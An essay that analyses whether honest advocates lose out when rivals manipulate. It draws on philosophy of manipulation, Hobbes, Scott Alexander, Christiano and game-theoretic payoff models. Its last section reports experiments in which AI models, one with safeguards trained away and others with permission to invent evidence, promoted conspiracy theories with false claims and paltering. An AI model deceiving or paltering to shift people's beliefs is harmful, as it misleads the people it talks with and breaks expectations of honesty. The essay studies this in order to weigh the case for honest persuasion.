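# Staying honest when rivals manipulate: unilateral restraint in persuasion about values

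## What is unilateral restraint, and why might it amount to disarmament?

Unilateral restraint in persuasion means using only honest ways of changing minds, whether or not rivals do the same. The rivals are groups that want the long-run future to follow their values, such as political parties, religious movements, charities, companies and governments. They all need to win people over, and they can do it by giving reasons or by deceiving and pressuring them. AI makes both approaches easier and more effective, because a model can write to or talk with many people at once and tailor each message to its recipient.

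This kind of restraint can be compared to disarmament. A country that scraps its weapons while its neighbours keep theirs may end up at their mercy. Similarly, a group that gives up manipulation while its rivals continue may let them shape the future. The worry is old, and even committed defenders of honest argument have partly accepted it.

### Honest persuasion, manipulation and paltering

Honest persuasion gives people accurate evidence and reasons they can check, so it succeeds more often when the claim is right. Manipulation deceives people or gets around their judgment, and it can succeed whether or not the claim is right. Paltering means misleading people with statements that are each true. For example, a landlord asked about damp is paltering if they reply that no tenant has complained this year when the flat has stood empty since last winter.

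Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups. Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for instance, define it as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Others treat it as trickery, as Claudia Mills does when she describes a manipulator as passing off bad reasons as good ones. A third group sees it as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as a doctor letting a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any definition will cover all the cases.

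An invented example shows how much turns on this. A campaign wants voters to create an ombudsman for future generations, an official who can delay laws whose costs fall on people not yet born. In a trial region the ombudsman delayed ten laws. Outside auditors judged that six of them came back better. The other four died, and one of those would have paid for a hospital. The campaign could write to a voter in any of these ways:

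- "The ombudsman delayed ten laws. Auditors judged that six came back better. Four died, including a hospital bill. We think the price was worth paying, and we attach the audit."
- "Auditors judged that six laws came back better after the ombudsman delayed them."
- "Picture your granddaughter asking why you did nothing. Most of your street has already signed."

The full account looks like plain honest persuasion, but its writer still had to choose whether to put the six successes or the four failures first. Such choices can affect decisions. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. Even if nobody can avoid framing, that does not excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passenger on a crowded subway train who cannot help bumping into people, and who uses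 that fact to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors. A campaign that puts the successes first because that order wins more votes is not fully honest, even if it attaches the audit.

The one-sentence version is paltering. It is manipulation if manipulation means trickery, and probably also if it means hidden influence, since the voter cannot see what the campaign left out. It is not manipulation if manipulation means pressure, because it puts no pressure on anyone.

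The granddaughter message reverses this. A voter can see what it is trying to do, as with guilt trips and peer pressure, which are awkward cases for the hidden-influence view for the same reason. If the campaign never counted the signatures on the street, that sentence is simple deception, but the appeal to the granddaughter is harder to classify. Ordinary moral argument often asks people to imagine being on the receiving end, and few would call every such appeal manipulative. In a campaign about future people, imagining one of them may be the most relevant thing a voter could do.

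Defining manipulation as influence that works whether or not the claim is right is closest to Moti Gorin's view that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. This definition also leaves open whether manipulation is ever justified. Allen Wood argues for definitions of this sort, and with good reason here, because if the word simply meant "wrongful influence", nobody could ask whether an honest side may ever use it. But no definition removes the grey area, so two campaigns can each sincerely believe that they argue honestly and that the other manipulates. How much a group gives up through restraint also depends on where it draws the line, and it gives up a good deal more if it rules out paltering and guilt as well as lies.

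### Two kinds of restraint

A group worried about AI persuasion can hold back in two ways. It can refuse to manipulate people but still use AI freely to gather evidence, draft letters and answer voters' questions at any hour. Or it can leave all persuasion to people.

A group that refuses to manipulate people loses only the influence it would have won by misleading or pressuring them. A group that refuses all AI persuasion also loses reach and speed, so it falls behind even rivals who argue honestly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, complains in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) that real debate does not scale, because it changes minds slowly and one person at a time. An AI model can hold any number of one-to-one conversations. If those conversations are honest, a group that refuses them may be giving up the tool most likely to overcome this limit, which is the main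 weakness of honest persuasion.

There is still a case for refusing to manipulate. A group can manipulate through a machine without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm might well end up using tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human, though no human chose them. This would count as manipulation on Michael Klenk's account, which defines a manipulator as someone who does not care whether a method of influence reveals reasons to its target. On that view, good intentions are not enough, and a group that uses AI has to check how the system persuades.

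The obvious safeguard is a truth constraint, an instruction or training that makes an AI model persuade only with claims it takes to be accurate. It would rule out the uncounted signatures but allow the one-sentence message about the auditors, because everything in it is true.

### The disarmament argument

The argument that restraint hands victory to rivals has more steps than people usually give it:

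1. Groups with different values compete for influence over the long-run future, and what one gains the others mostly lose. (Empirical)
2. Manipulation wins influence that honest persuasion would not, even after subtracting what it costs its user. (Empirical)
3. Some rivals will manipulate whatever the honest side does. (Empirical)
4. So a side that restrains itself alone loses, whatever the merit of its values. (Inference from the claims above)
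5. Letting worse values shape the future is a greater evil than manipulating people. (Moral)
6. So the honest side should answer in kind, which means using manipulation because a rival has used it. (Conclusion)

This argument depends on a moral claim, though it can easily sound like hard-headed realism. Facts about rivals cannot by themselves establish that anyone should lie. The moral claim assumes that the side making the argument has the better values, and its rivals assume the same about themselves.

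It also doesn't follow that an honest side loses "whatever the merit of its values." Suppose that honest argument on both sides would leave 55 of 100 voters supporting the better case and 45 the worse. If the worse side's manipulation wins over three of the 55, the better side still wins, 52 to 48. If it wins over eight, the better side loses, 47 to 53. The better side loses only if manipulation shifts the margin by more than the lead it would have had under honest argument, and only measurement can show whether that happens.

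In the same example, if both sides manipulate equally well, the two groups of eight cancel out and the result goes back to 55 against 45. This is the best argument for answering in kind, but two campaigns will seldom manipulate with exactly equal skill. Manipulation may also damage the public's ability to judge, which harms every side. Voters who judge less well give less weight to the better case, so its ten-vote lead shrinks and the result comes to depend on who is better at manipulating.

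### Hobbes, and a quarrel on Facebook

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that one-sided restraint is dangerous. His "laws of nature" are rules for living in peace, such as keeping agreements and treating others as equals. In chapter 15, he writes that these laws always oblige people to want them to take effect, but oblige people to act on them only where there is some security that others will too. A man who was modest and kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himselfe a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruine." Hobbes argues similarly in chapter 14 that when no power enforces an agreement, whoever performs his part first betrays himself to his enemy.

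Hobbes gives manipulators less support than this suggests. The ruin he has in mind is death, and he excuses a person from acting on the rules because of the right to stay alive. A movement that loses an argument about values usually survives and can argue again. Hobbes also replies to a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever he would benefit. Hobbes answers that nobody survives alone and that a man who declares he would deceive his own helpers cannot expect any alliance to accept him, except by mistake.

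In early 2014 an activist applied this idea to public argument in a Facebook quarrel with Alexander. Alexander had written a post debunking a false statistic about rape accusations, and the activist, who thought the cause mattered more than the statistic, criticized him for it. Alexander replied in *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014), where he quotes the activist at length under a made-up name. The activist complained that Alexander's circle, the "rationalist community", liked to say that rationality is about winning, yet kept losing and would not learn from the people who won. In a war for survival, he wrote, you use every weapon because you assume the enemy will. He thought holding back would achieve nothing because rivals will manipulate regardless: "whether or not I use certain weapons has zero impact" on whether others use them against him.

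Alexander summed up the advice as a licence to lie, insult and silence people whenever the fight is important enough, and then turned it on its author. The activist thought sexism so harmful that it justified lies. Alexander thought lies and mud-slinging harmful to society. By the same rule, then, he could feed malicious stories about the activist to the press until they destroyed his reputation, and it was hard to see how the activist could object. (He did not do it.)

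This is a good reply to one part of the argument, because it shows that nobody can reserve the licence for good causes when everyone who uses it believes in their cause. But it doesn't address the prediction, since the activist could still say that his enemies will lie about him anyway. To answer him, Alexander has to show that one side's restraint can lead the other side to hold back too. He tries to do this in much of the rest of his essay, with examples that range from religious toleration to the Christmas truce of the First World War.

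Three years later, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, he disputed another of the activist's ideas, that weapons are neutral. He argued that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because, under good conditions, it is stronger in the hands of whoever is right. Violence, stirring rhetoric and well-made documentaries are symmetric weapons, which serve any cause equally well, so a side that relies on them should expect to win about half the time, by luck. But he conceded that people should use symmetric weapons too, because "the other side's going to use theirs" and abstaining would leave them at a disadvantage. His examples were rhetoric, film and force, and he did not retract what he had said about lies. Still, he had accepted a large part of the disarmament argument for the kind of emotional appeal that is hardest to classify.

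### If the result is permanent

Alexander's defence of honesty depends on time, because debate wins slowly, through a small advantage that keeps adding up. He acknowledged this weakness in *LINK*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about the 2014 quarrel, where he commented that defecting is usually a bad strategy in the long term and a good one in the short term. It might therefore make sense for a cause that won't survive unless it fixes its immediate problem.

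A contest over the long-run future could be like that. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider how humanity might survive and still miss most of the good it could have achieved. They suggest that false beliefs might spread because they have more "memetic power" than true ones, meaning they catch on more easily. Some ideas might be "epistemic black holes", which people are very likely to adopt once they consider them, and which then discourage any further change of mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse are discussing non-moral beliefs, but an ideology that spread by its appeal rather than its truth could presumably trap people in the same way. They also worry about early lock-in, in which the chance of a very good future has already gone by the time the most important decisions are made. If a misled public, or a few misled leaders, settled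 something that later generations could not undo, a method of persuasion that took a century to succeed would be no use. All this is speculative, but it explains why someone might think that losing this argument comes closer to Hobbes's ruin than losing an election does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss a close relative of the disarmament argument. If very few futures are really good, and other people will never come to share one's values, gathering as much power as possible can seem the only sensible course. They answer with rough numbers. Suppose that reflection never brings people together, and that someone with a billionth of the world's power multiplies it a hundredfold in a lifetime. That adds about a millionth of the value that total control would bring. If good arguments do draw people towards similar views, the future is likely to be worth far more to begin with, and a lifetime's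 work could plausibly improve its prospects by a larger fraction. So they advise acting mostly as if convergence were possible.

For persuasion, this is a reason to protect people's ability to follow an argument, since convergence would depend on it. But the numbers are for one person with a tiny share of power, and a government or a giant company could fairly argue that the calculation is different in its case.

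### Copying a rival's strategy

The disarmament argument supposes that a manipulator has a route to influence that the honest side lacks. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, offers a way to think about when that is true. It concerns unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is "flexible" if the group can decide later what to do with it. The name comes from a proof technique in game theory, which shows that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too.

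The assumption rests on a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources, and humans are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% and each as good at gaining influence as the AI. Each group should end up with the same share as the AI, so humans together should keep 99%. By the same reasoning, a human movement with 30% of the resources should keep about 30% of the influence, provided it can copy whatever its rivals do.

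Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, several of which concern persuasion. He calls one of them persuasion as fragility. If an AI system serves "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can change what Paul wants instead of harming him. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under very tight controls, but that is a miserable way to live, and many would refuse to do it. A movement that stays open to argument has the same weakness, because rivals can manipulate its members and leaders as well as the public, and the movement would not protect its own people by taking up manipulation too.

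Asymmetric persuasion arises when some values are easier to spread than others. It might be easier to talk people into a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than into values that are subtle and hard to state. The simple ideology could then grow by persuasion in a way the subtle values could not. Christiano, who credits the researcher Wei Dai with stressing this problem, thinks it matters more than fragility because it arises even before anyone builds very powerful AI. It also complicates the case for answering manipulation with manipulation, since a side that loses because its values are hard to explain could manipulate as much as its rivals and still lose. That side could promote a cruder version of its values, but then it would be persuading people to adopt the cruder version rather than the values it holds.

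The last exception on Christiano's list fits unilateral restraint best. People care about how they get resources as well as how much they get, and "an agent without such scruples could potentially pull ahead." The honest side knows the rival's strategy and could copy it, but chooses not to. If such scruples are strong, Christiano thinks the assumption probably breaks down, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He doubts that the effect would be large, though he isn't confident, and he treats the assumption as false but close enough to the truth to act on. He also points out that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it.

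A separate difficulty is that rivals might never agree to stop manipulating. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith complained that people conflate two problems. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so coordination can help, at least in principle. Good values may also face a disadvantage because of their own content, including moral constraints, and then the party that benefits has no reason to give up its advantage. A contest in manipulation could be either kind of problem. Two movements that would both prefer to argue honestly could negotiate an agreement to do so, but a movement that expects to lose an honest argument has no reason to join one.

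## Is the contest a prisoner's dilemma?

The disarmament argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised October 2025) gives the usual story, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both confess, they are worse off than if both had kept quiet.

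Two rival groups could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by manipulating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. They could instead be in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if the other restrains and manipulation if the other manipulates. An honest group that fully trusts its rival to hold back has a selfish reason to do the same in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

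### Gains, costs and common damage

Suppose two groups compete for public support. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to manipulate. Three quantities determine how well they do, all in points worth one percentage point of support each:

- g is the support a manipulator takes from its rival.
- c is the manipulator's private cost, such as money, or supporters who leave in disgust.
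- d is the common damage that each manipulator does to both sides, by leaving the public less able to judge what anyone tells it.

| What the two sides do | Payoff to your side | If g = 10, c = 2, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Only your side manipulates | g − c − d | 5 |
| Only your side restrains itself | −g − d | −13 |
| Both manipulate | −c − 2d | −8 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real contest over values. If both sides manipulate, what they take from each other cancels out, and each is left with its own cost and twice the damage that one side's manipulation would cause.

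Against an honest rival, switching from restraint to manipulation changes a group's payoff from 0 to g − c − d. Against a manipulator, it changes the payoff from −g − d to −c − 2d, and the difference is again g − c − d. So manipulation is the better choice in both cases, or "dominates" restraint, exactly when g is greater than c + d. Here g is 10 and c + d is 5, so the contest is a prisoner's dilemma in which both groups manipulate and get −8, although both would get 0 if they stayed honest.

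With these numbers, a group gains 5 points by manipulating whether or not its rival does. A group that manipulates only because its rival does is therefore either not in a prisoner's dilemma or has misjudged its own interests. If the activist who quarrelled with Alexander on Facebook was in a prisoner's dilemma, he had as strong a selfish reason to lie about scrupulously honest enemies as about dishonest ones.

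Not every contest over support is a prisoner's dilemma. If g were only 4, a group would lose a point by manipulating, whether or not its rival manipulated, so both groups would stay honest without an agreement. If manipulation used no resources and did the public no harm, so that c and d were both zero, each side would get 0 whether both manipulated or both held back, and neither would have a reason to want a truce. Rivals can gain from an agreement only if manipulation wastes something. In the worked case, each manipulator moves 10 points from one side to the other and destroys 8, of which 2 are resources it uses up and 6 are damage.

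### When manipulating alone costs more

The private harm to a group that manipulates might depend on what its rival does. A group that manipulates alone stands out, but voters who catch both groups manipulating may dismiss it as something everyone does. Suppose a group loses 9 points this way if it manipulates alone, and each group loses 2 if both do. A lone manipulator now gets 10 − 9 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. But against a manipulator, restraint still brings −13 and manipulation −8. Each group therefore does best by matching its rival, which makes the contest an assurance game.

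There is some indirect evidence for this pattern. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023), in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, cite research suggesting that voters are more likely to turn against a candidate who attacks first than against one who responds to an attack. But attacks can be honest, and a candidate who responds has already seen what the opponent did, whereas neither group in this game has seen what the other did.

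Even in an assurance game, honest groups can conclude that they should manipulate. If the rival manipulates, a group that holds back scores 5 points less than if it had manipulated too (−13 instead of −8). If the rival is honest, a group that manipulates scores only 2 points less than if it had held back. So restraint has the higher expected score only if the chance that the rival will hold back is above five in seven, or about 71%. A group that had no idea what to expect, and so put the chance at 50%, would manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this situation a "stag hunt dilemma", after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

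Such mistakes are more likely because the line between manipulation and honest persuasion is unclear. If one campaign misreads its rival's heartfelt appeals as emotional blackmail, its confidence that the rival will stay honest may fall below 71%. It may then start manipulating, even though both campaigns would have preferred an honest contest.

A truce also fails if only one side faces the original payoffs. Suppose manipulating alone takes 9 points off your group's payoff but only 2 off your rival's, because your rival's supporters don't mind. Your rival then gains by manipulating whatever you do. You would have kept a truce, but if you know your rival will manipulate, your best reply is to do the same, and you both end up at −8.

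Manipulation could also use up more of each side's resources when both manipulate, perhaps because a wary public forces each to spend more. If a group lost 2 points by manipulating alone and 9 when both sides did it, a group facing a manipulator would get −13 by staying honest and −15 by manipulating too. Game theorists call this "chicken", after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. An honest group should then put up with its losses, but its rival may manipulate because it expects the group to do so.

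### More factions, and unequal ones

Contests over values often have many sides. Suppose there are ten factions of equal strength, and each manipulator takes 10 points evenly from the other nine while doing 3 points of damage to everyone, itself included. Manipulating still improves a faction's own result by 5 points, so the temptation is the same as before. But if all ten manipulate, each ends up at −32, because it loses 2 points by manipulating and 30 from the combined damage.

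An honest faction among ten is still safer than an honest group with a single rival. With two sides, a lone manipulator leaves its rival at −13, worse off than if both had manipulated. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls someone who exploits a cooperative group this badly a "foul-dealer". His main example is a person who keeps their weapons when everyone else in Hobbes's state of nature disarms. With ten factions, each of the others loses only about 4 points to a lone manipulator, and eight of the ten would have to manipulate before an honest faction did worse than it would if everyone manipulated. So a lone manipulator among many factions is less like the armed person in Pettit's example, unless it can use its early gains to take permanent control.

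Having more sides can also reduce the temptation to manipulate, at least when that means smearing an opponent, because the voters it drives away may go to someone else. Galasso and colleagues tested this with real votes in the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town in southern Italy. Volunteers for one challenger canvassed a third of the 55 precincts with a positive message and another third with an attack on the incumbent, and did not canvass the rest. The attack raised the vote share of the other main challenger, who had no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points. In an online experiment with three invented candidates, the candidate who was neither attacker nor target gained 17.1 points, while the attacker lost support and the target was barely affected.

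In the model, if half of the 10 points went to a bystander, the manipulator would gain 5, give up 2 and suffer 3, and so break even. Such a split helps only against smears, because a faction that wins converts with a false promise does not have to share them.

Relative strength affects who attacks and who is attacked. In Skaperdas and Grofman (1995), *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, the leader of a two-candidate race campaigns more positively and less negatively than the challenger. In a three-candidate race, no candidate attacks the weaker of their two opponents. If manipulators choose their targets in the same way, a small honest faction may escape the worst attacks, but one that takes the lead should expect to become a target.

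The contest can stop being a prisoner's dilemma when one side can take much more by manipulating than the other. Suppose a large company can take 20 points from a small charity by manipulating the public, and the charity can take only 4 back. If c and d are still 2 and 3, the company gets 8 when both manipulate, so it prefers mutual manipulation to a truce. When the company manipulates, the charity gets −23 if it stays honest and −24 if it manipulates too. The charity should therefore stay honest for purely selfish reasons, though it still loses heavily.

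The stronger side turns down a truce whenever its advantage in manipulative power is greater than c + 2d, which is 8 points here. Carlsmith thinks coordination cannot solve this problem. He compares it to cooperating with a "defect bot", a player that defects no matter how nicely others treat it.

### If what matters is that the right values win

The argument so far has assumed that each side wants only its own success. Many advocates would say they want the right values to win, and support their own because they think those are right. For them, manipulation carries a further risk, because it could help the wrong values win.

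Suppose two sides hold rival views, exactly one view is right, and you are 70% sure that it is yours. If both sides are honest, the right one wins with probability 0.75. If only one side manipulates, it wins with probability 0.9, whether it is right or wrong. If both manipulate, each wins with probability 0.5.

| What the two sides do | How to work it out | Chance that the right values win |
|---|---|---|
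| Both restrain themselves | assumed | 0.75 |
| Only your side manipulates | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Only your side restrains itself | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Both manipulate | assumed | 0.50 |

If your rival is just as confident in the opposite view, they face the same four payoffs. Each of you does better by showing restraint if the other does (0.75 against 0.66) and by manipulating if the other manipulates (0.50 against 0.34). This makes the contest an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, even though the model leaves out any harm that manipulation does to the manipulator or the public.

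Your side would win an honest contest with probability 0.6, because it has a 75% chance of winning if it is right and a 25% chance if it is wrong. Manipulating an honest rival raises that probability to 0.9. An advocate who judged by victories alone would think manipulation had worked, although it had made the right values less likely to win.

Manipulation raises the chance that the right values win from 0.75 to 0.9 if you are right, but cuts it from 0.75 to 0.1 if you are wrong. You would be risking 65 percentage points to gain 15, which is worth it only if you are more than 81.25% confident that you are right.

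The threshold depends on how well honest argument works. If manipulation never failed, the threshold would be exactly 75%, the reliability of the honest contest. A group that could always manipulate people successfully should then do so only if its own judgement is more reliable than a fair public argument.

If the rival manipulates, an advocate needs much less confidence in their own view to have a reason to manipulate too. Restraint then gives the rival a 90% chance of winning, while manipulating in response gives the right values an even chance. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks their own view is more likely right than wrong. So an advocate who is 70% sure has a reason to manipulate in response, but not to manipulate first. As in the earlier assurance game, suspicion can also lead to manipulation that neither side wants, because restraint is the better choice for this advocate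 only if the rival is more than 64% likely to hold back.

If each side is more than 81% confident that its own values are right, the contest is again a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who is 95% sure expects the right values to win with probability 0.86 if only their own side manipulates, compared with 0.75 if neither side does. Their equally confident opponent reasons the same way, so both manipulate and the probability falls to 0.5.

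*The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (MBlume, 2009), a LessWrong post, describes a similar trap for two doctors who both want to save a village. One is more than 99% sure that the disease is malaria, and the other is just as sure that it is bird flu. The first can choose 5,000 doses of malaria medicine or 10,000 doses of bird flu medicine, and the second can choose 5,000 doses of bird flu medicine or 10,000 doses of malaria medicine. If each chooses the medicine they believe in, the village gets 5,000 useful doses. If each chooses the medicine they think is worthless, it gets 10,000. The doctors share a goal but still face a prisoner's dilemma because they disagree about the facts.

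MBlume prefers that the doctors share their evidence and agree on a probability. That would work for the advocates too. If both came to think that one view was 70% likely to be right, they would agree that mutual restraint was best, and the side with the less likely view would want to stay honest whatever the other did. One commenter objected that a diagnosis can be tested, while there are no tests for wants and desires. If some disputes about values can't be tested either, the advocates may have no evidence to share, and then it is less clear what being 70% sure of one's values means.

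### Overconfidence and other weak points

The 81% threshold protects honest argument only if people know how often they are wrong. Suppose an advocate feels 90% sure, but people who feel that sure about such questions are right only 70% of the time. The advocate expects manipulation to raise the right values' chances from 75% to 82%, but it actually lowers them to 66%. If both sides feel 90% sure, at least one is badly mistaken, and neither can tell which from the feeling alone.

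In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander remarks that everyone "from statisticians to Brexiteers" knows that they are right. Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, gives American partisans a reason to doubt it. Their beliefs fall into two camps, even though many of the disputed questions are logically unrelated. For one camp to be right about all of them, the other would have to be reliably wrong across unrelated questions, and that would need an explanation. The chance of being right about everything also falls with each uncertain belief you add. If you are 90% sure of each of two unrelated claims, you should be only 81% sure that both are true, and with five such claims, only 59% sure that all are.

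Overconfident people may also have an advantage in the contest. Carlsmith suggests that less reflective or cautious agents might outcompete others even while making mistakes by their own standards. In this contest, the side that never doubts itself manipulates first and wins nine times in ten, unless its more thoughtful rival also manipulates. A careful group can judge its own confidence perfectly and still have to deal with an overconfident rival.

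The figure of 0.75 for honest contests is another weak point. It represents Alexander's claim that logical debate favours whoever is right, which he made only for ideal conditions that he admitted might never occur. If honest debate were no better than a coin toss, the threshold would fall to 50%, and anyone who thought their view more likely right than wrong would have a reason to manipulate. Where honest debate does little to favour whoever is right, the case for restraint needs another basis, such as a moral objection to deceiving people.

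Common damage can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if nobody's values or confidence change. Suppose one round of manipulation leaves the public so confused that the right side's chance of winning the next honest contest falls from 0.75 to 0.65. An advocate who is 70% sure can still give the right side a 0.66 chance by manipulating alone, which is now better than the 0.65 from mutual restraint.

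The right values may have less than the even chance we assumed when both sides manipulate. That assumption treats manipulation as what Alexander calls a symmetric weapon, but simple ideologies may spread more easily than subtle values, as Christiano feared. If the right values won only 30% of the time when both sides manipulated, our 70%-sure advocate would do better to stay honest even against a manipulator, because the right values would then have a 34% chance of winning.

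Timing also matters. Both models assume that the two sides choose once, at the same time, so what each takes from the other can cancel out. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models two opposed elites who take turns in power and can pay to shift public opinion, which AI makes cheaper. The paper leaves open whether they persuade honestly. An elite has a reason to push opinion into a "semi-lock" region, where its rival would find it too expensive to move the public back.

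A large enough majority can deter a rival from trying to overturn it. Suppose winning is worth the effort of shifting opinion by at most ten points. A rival facing a 55–45 majority needs to shift just over five points, so it will try, but one facing 65–35 needs just over fifteen, so it will give up. Making persuasion easier helps a side build such a majority but also helps its rival overturn it, so it is hard to say in general whom it helps. But if the first side to manipulate can secure a majority that its rival won't try to overturn, a group that waits to see what its rival does may respond too late.

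Finally, real campaigners may not act according to their payoffs. In a study of German candidates, Maier et al. (2022), *Are candidates rational when it comes to negative campaigning?*, found that differences in what candidates expected to gain or lose by attacking seldom explained why their characteristics and circumstances affected how much they attacked. Some people will refuse to manipulate even when it would help them, and anger will lead others to manipulate when it has no benefit. The models still describe the incentives people face, which helps in working out what a remedy would have to change.

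### What a remedy would have to change

Some game theorists argue that a true prisoner's dilemma has no solution, because mutual restraint always leaves each player with a reason to defect. Rivals who want to escape one must therefore change the game, which they can do in several ways.

If the two sides meet repeatedly, manipulation has consequences in later rounds, even if g, c and d stay the same. In the original example, a group that manipulates an honest rival gains 5 points in that round but may lose 8 in every later round if the rival responds by manipulating from then on. The prospect of these losses cannot deter manipulation if the first round settles everything.

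Tools that make an audience harder to manipulate reduce g. If they cut it from 10 points to less than 5, manipulation would no longer be worthwhile. For advocates who care about the right values, such tools would reduce a lone manipulator's chance of winning. If that chance fell from 0.9 to 0.8, an advocate would need to be about 92% sure of their own values before manipulating an honest rival, and at 0.75 even certainty would not be enough.

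An enforceable ban raises c. In the original example, a manipulator gains 5 points by manipulating, so the expected penalty must exceed 5 points. A 20-point penalty would be enough if enforcers caught more than one manipulator in four.

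## How much persuasive power does an honest advocate give up?

An advocate who refuses to manipulate gives up the extra support that manipulation would have won. In the earlier model this was g, and its value of 10 points was only an illustration. Experiments with AI persuaders now give a better idea of its size, because researchers can ask the same AI to argue the same case with and without permission to deceive. The results suggest that an advocate gives up little by not lying when the evidence is good, but a lot when it is bad.

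### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which involved 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then had a text conversation with an AI model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Afterwards, they rated their belief again. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model that argued against them was nearly always arguing for the truth.

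The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o after extra training had removed almost all its safeguards. The model could invent evidence for or against a theory. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the model debunked it. The difference in size between these effects was small enough to be due to chance. The second study used the standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, and the results were similar. In the third, the researchers required the model to be truthful instead of allowing it to invent evidence.

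| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Under the truth constraint, the promoting side lost about 7 of its 12 points. The debunking side lost about 2 of its 13, a drop that could be due to chance. But the standard model had rarely invented evidence when debunking, even though it was allowed to, so the constraint removed few false claims. The version without safeguards better shows how much lying adds to a true case. When debunking, it made false claims nearly three times as often as the constrained model but lowered belief by only about one point more.

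The drop from 12 points to 4.6 probably overstates what a human propagandist would lose by giving up lies. In about 15% of the promotion conversations, the constrained model did not promote the theory. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief among participants in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. A committed campaigner would not change sides this way. When the model kept to its task, it retained 64% of the standard model's effect, or between 7 and 8 points. This third study is also weaker evidence than the others, because its participants joined separately from those in the second study and the researchers did not preregister its analysis.

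### Misleading people without lying

Seven or eight points is a large gain for a false theory promoted with mostly true statements. A model can achieve this by paltering, for instance by choosing suggestive facts and omitting the context that explains them. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of promotion conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second, not far below the averages for all conversations.

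A truth constraint does not make a persuader honest. A conspiracy theorist's list of odd coincidences would satisfy it, as would the ombudsman campaign's one-sentence message. A fully honest persuader would also volunteer facts that weaken their case. Costello and colleagues did not test a persuader who did that, so their results show how much persuasive power is lost by giving up lies, but not by giving up paltering (misleading people with true statements). The loss from giving up paltering is presumably much larger for a false claim, which has little else to support it once lies are ruled out.

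Their fourth study compared four leading models of the time, each with its standard safeguards and with explicit permission to invent evidence. This is what happened when the instructions told them to promote a theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
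| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini and was at least as persuasive, which is another sign that lies don't account for most of the persuasive effect. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, so a campaign that used it to spread a falsehood would have damaged its own cause. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists instructions to promote a falsehood, but a campaign that wants to lie can use a different model.

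### What people would repeat

Campaigns want supporters to persuade other people, not only to believe. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. Promoting the theory had a much smaller effect. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion who would post in favour by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance, and Gemini had no clear effect.

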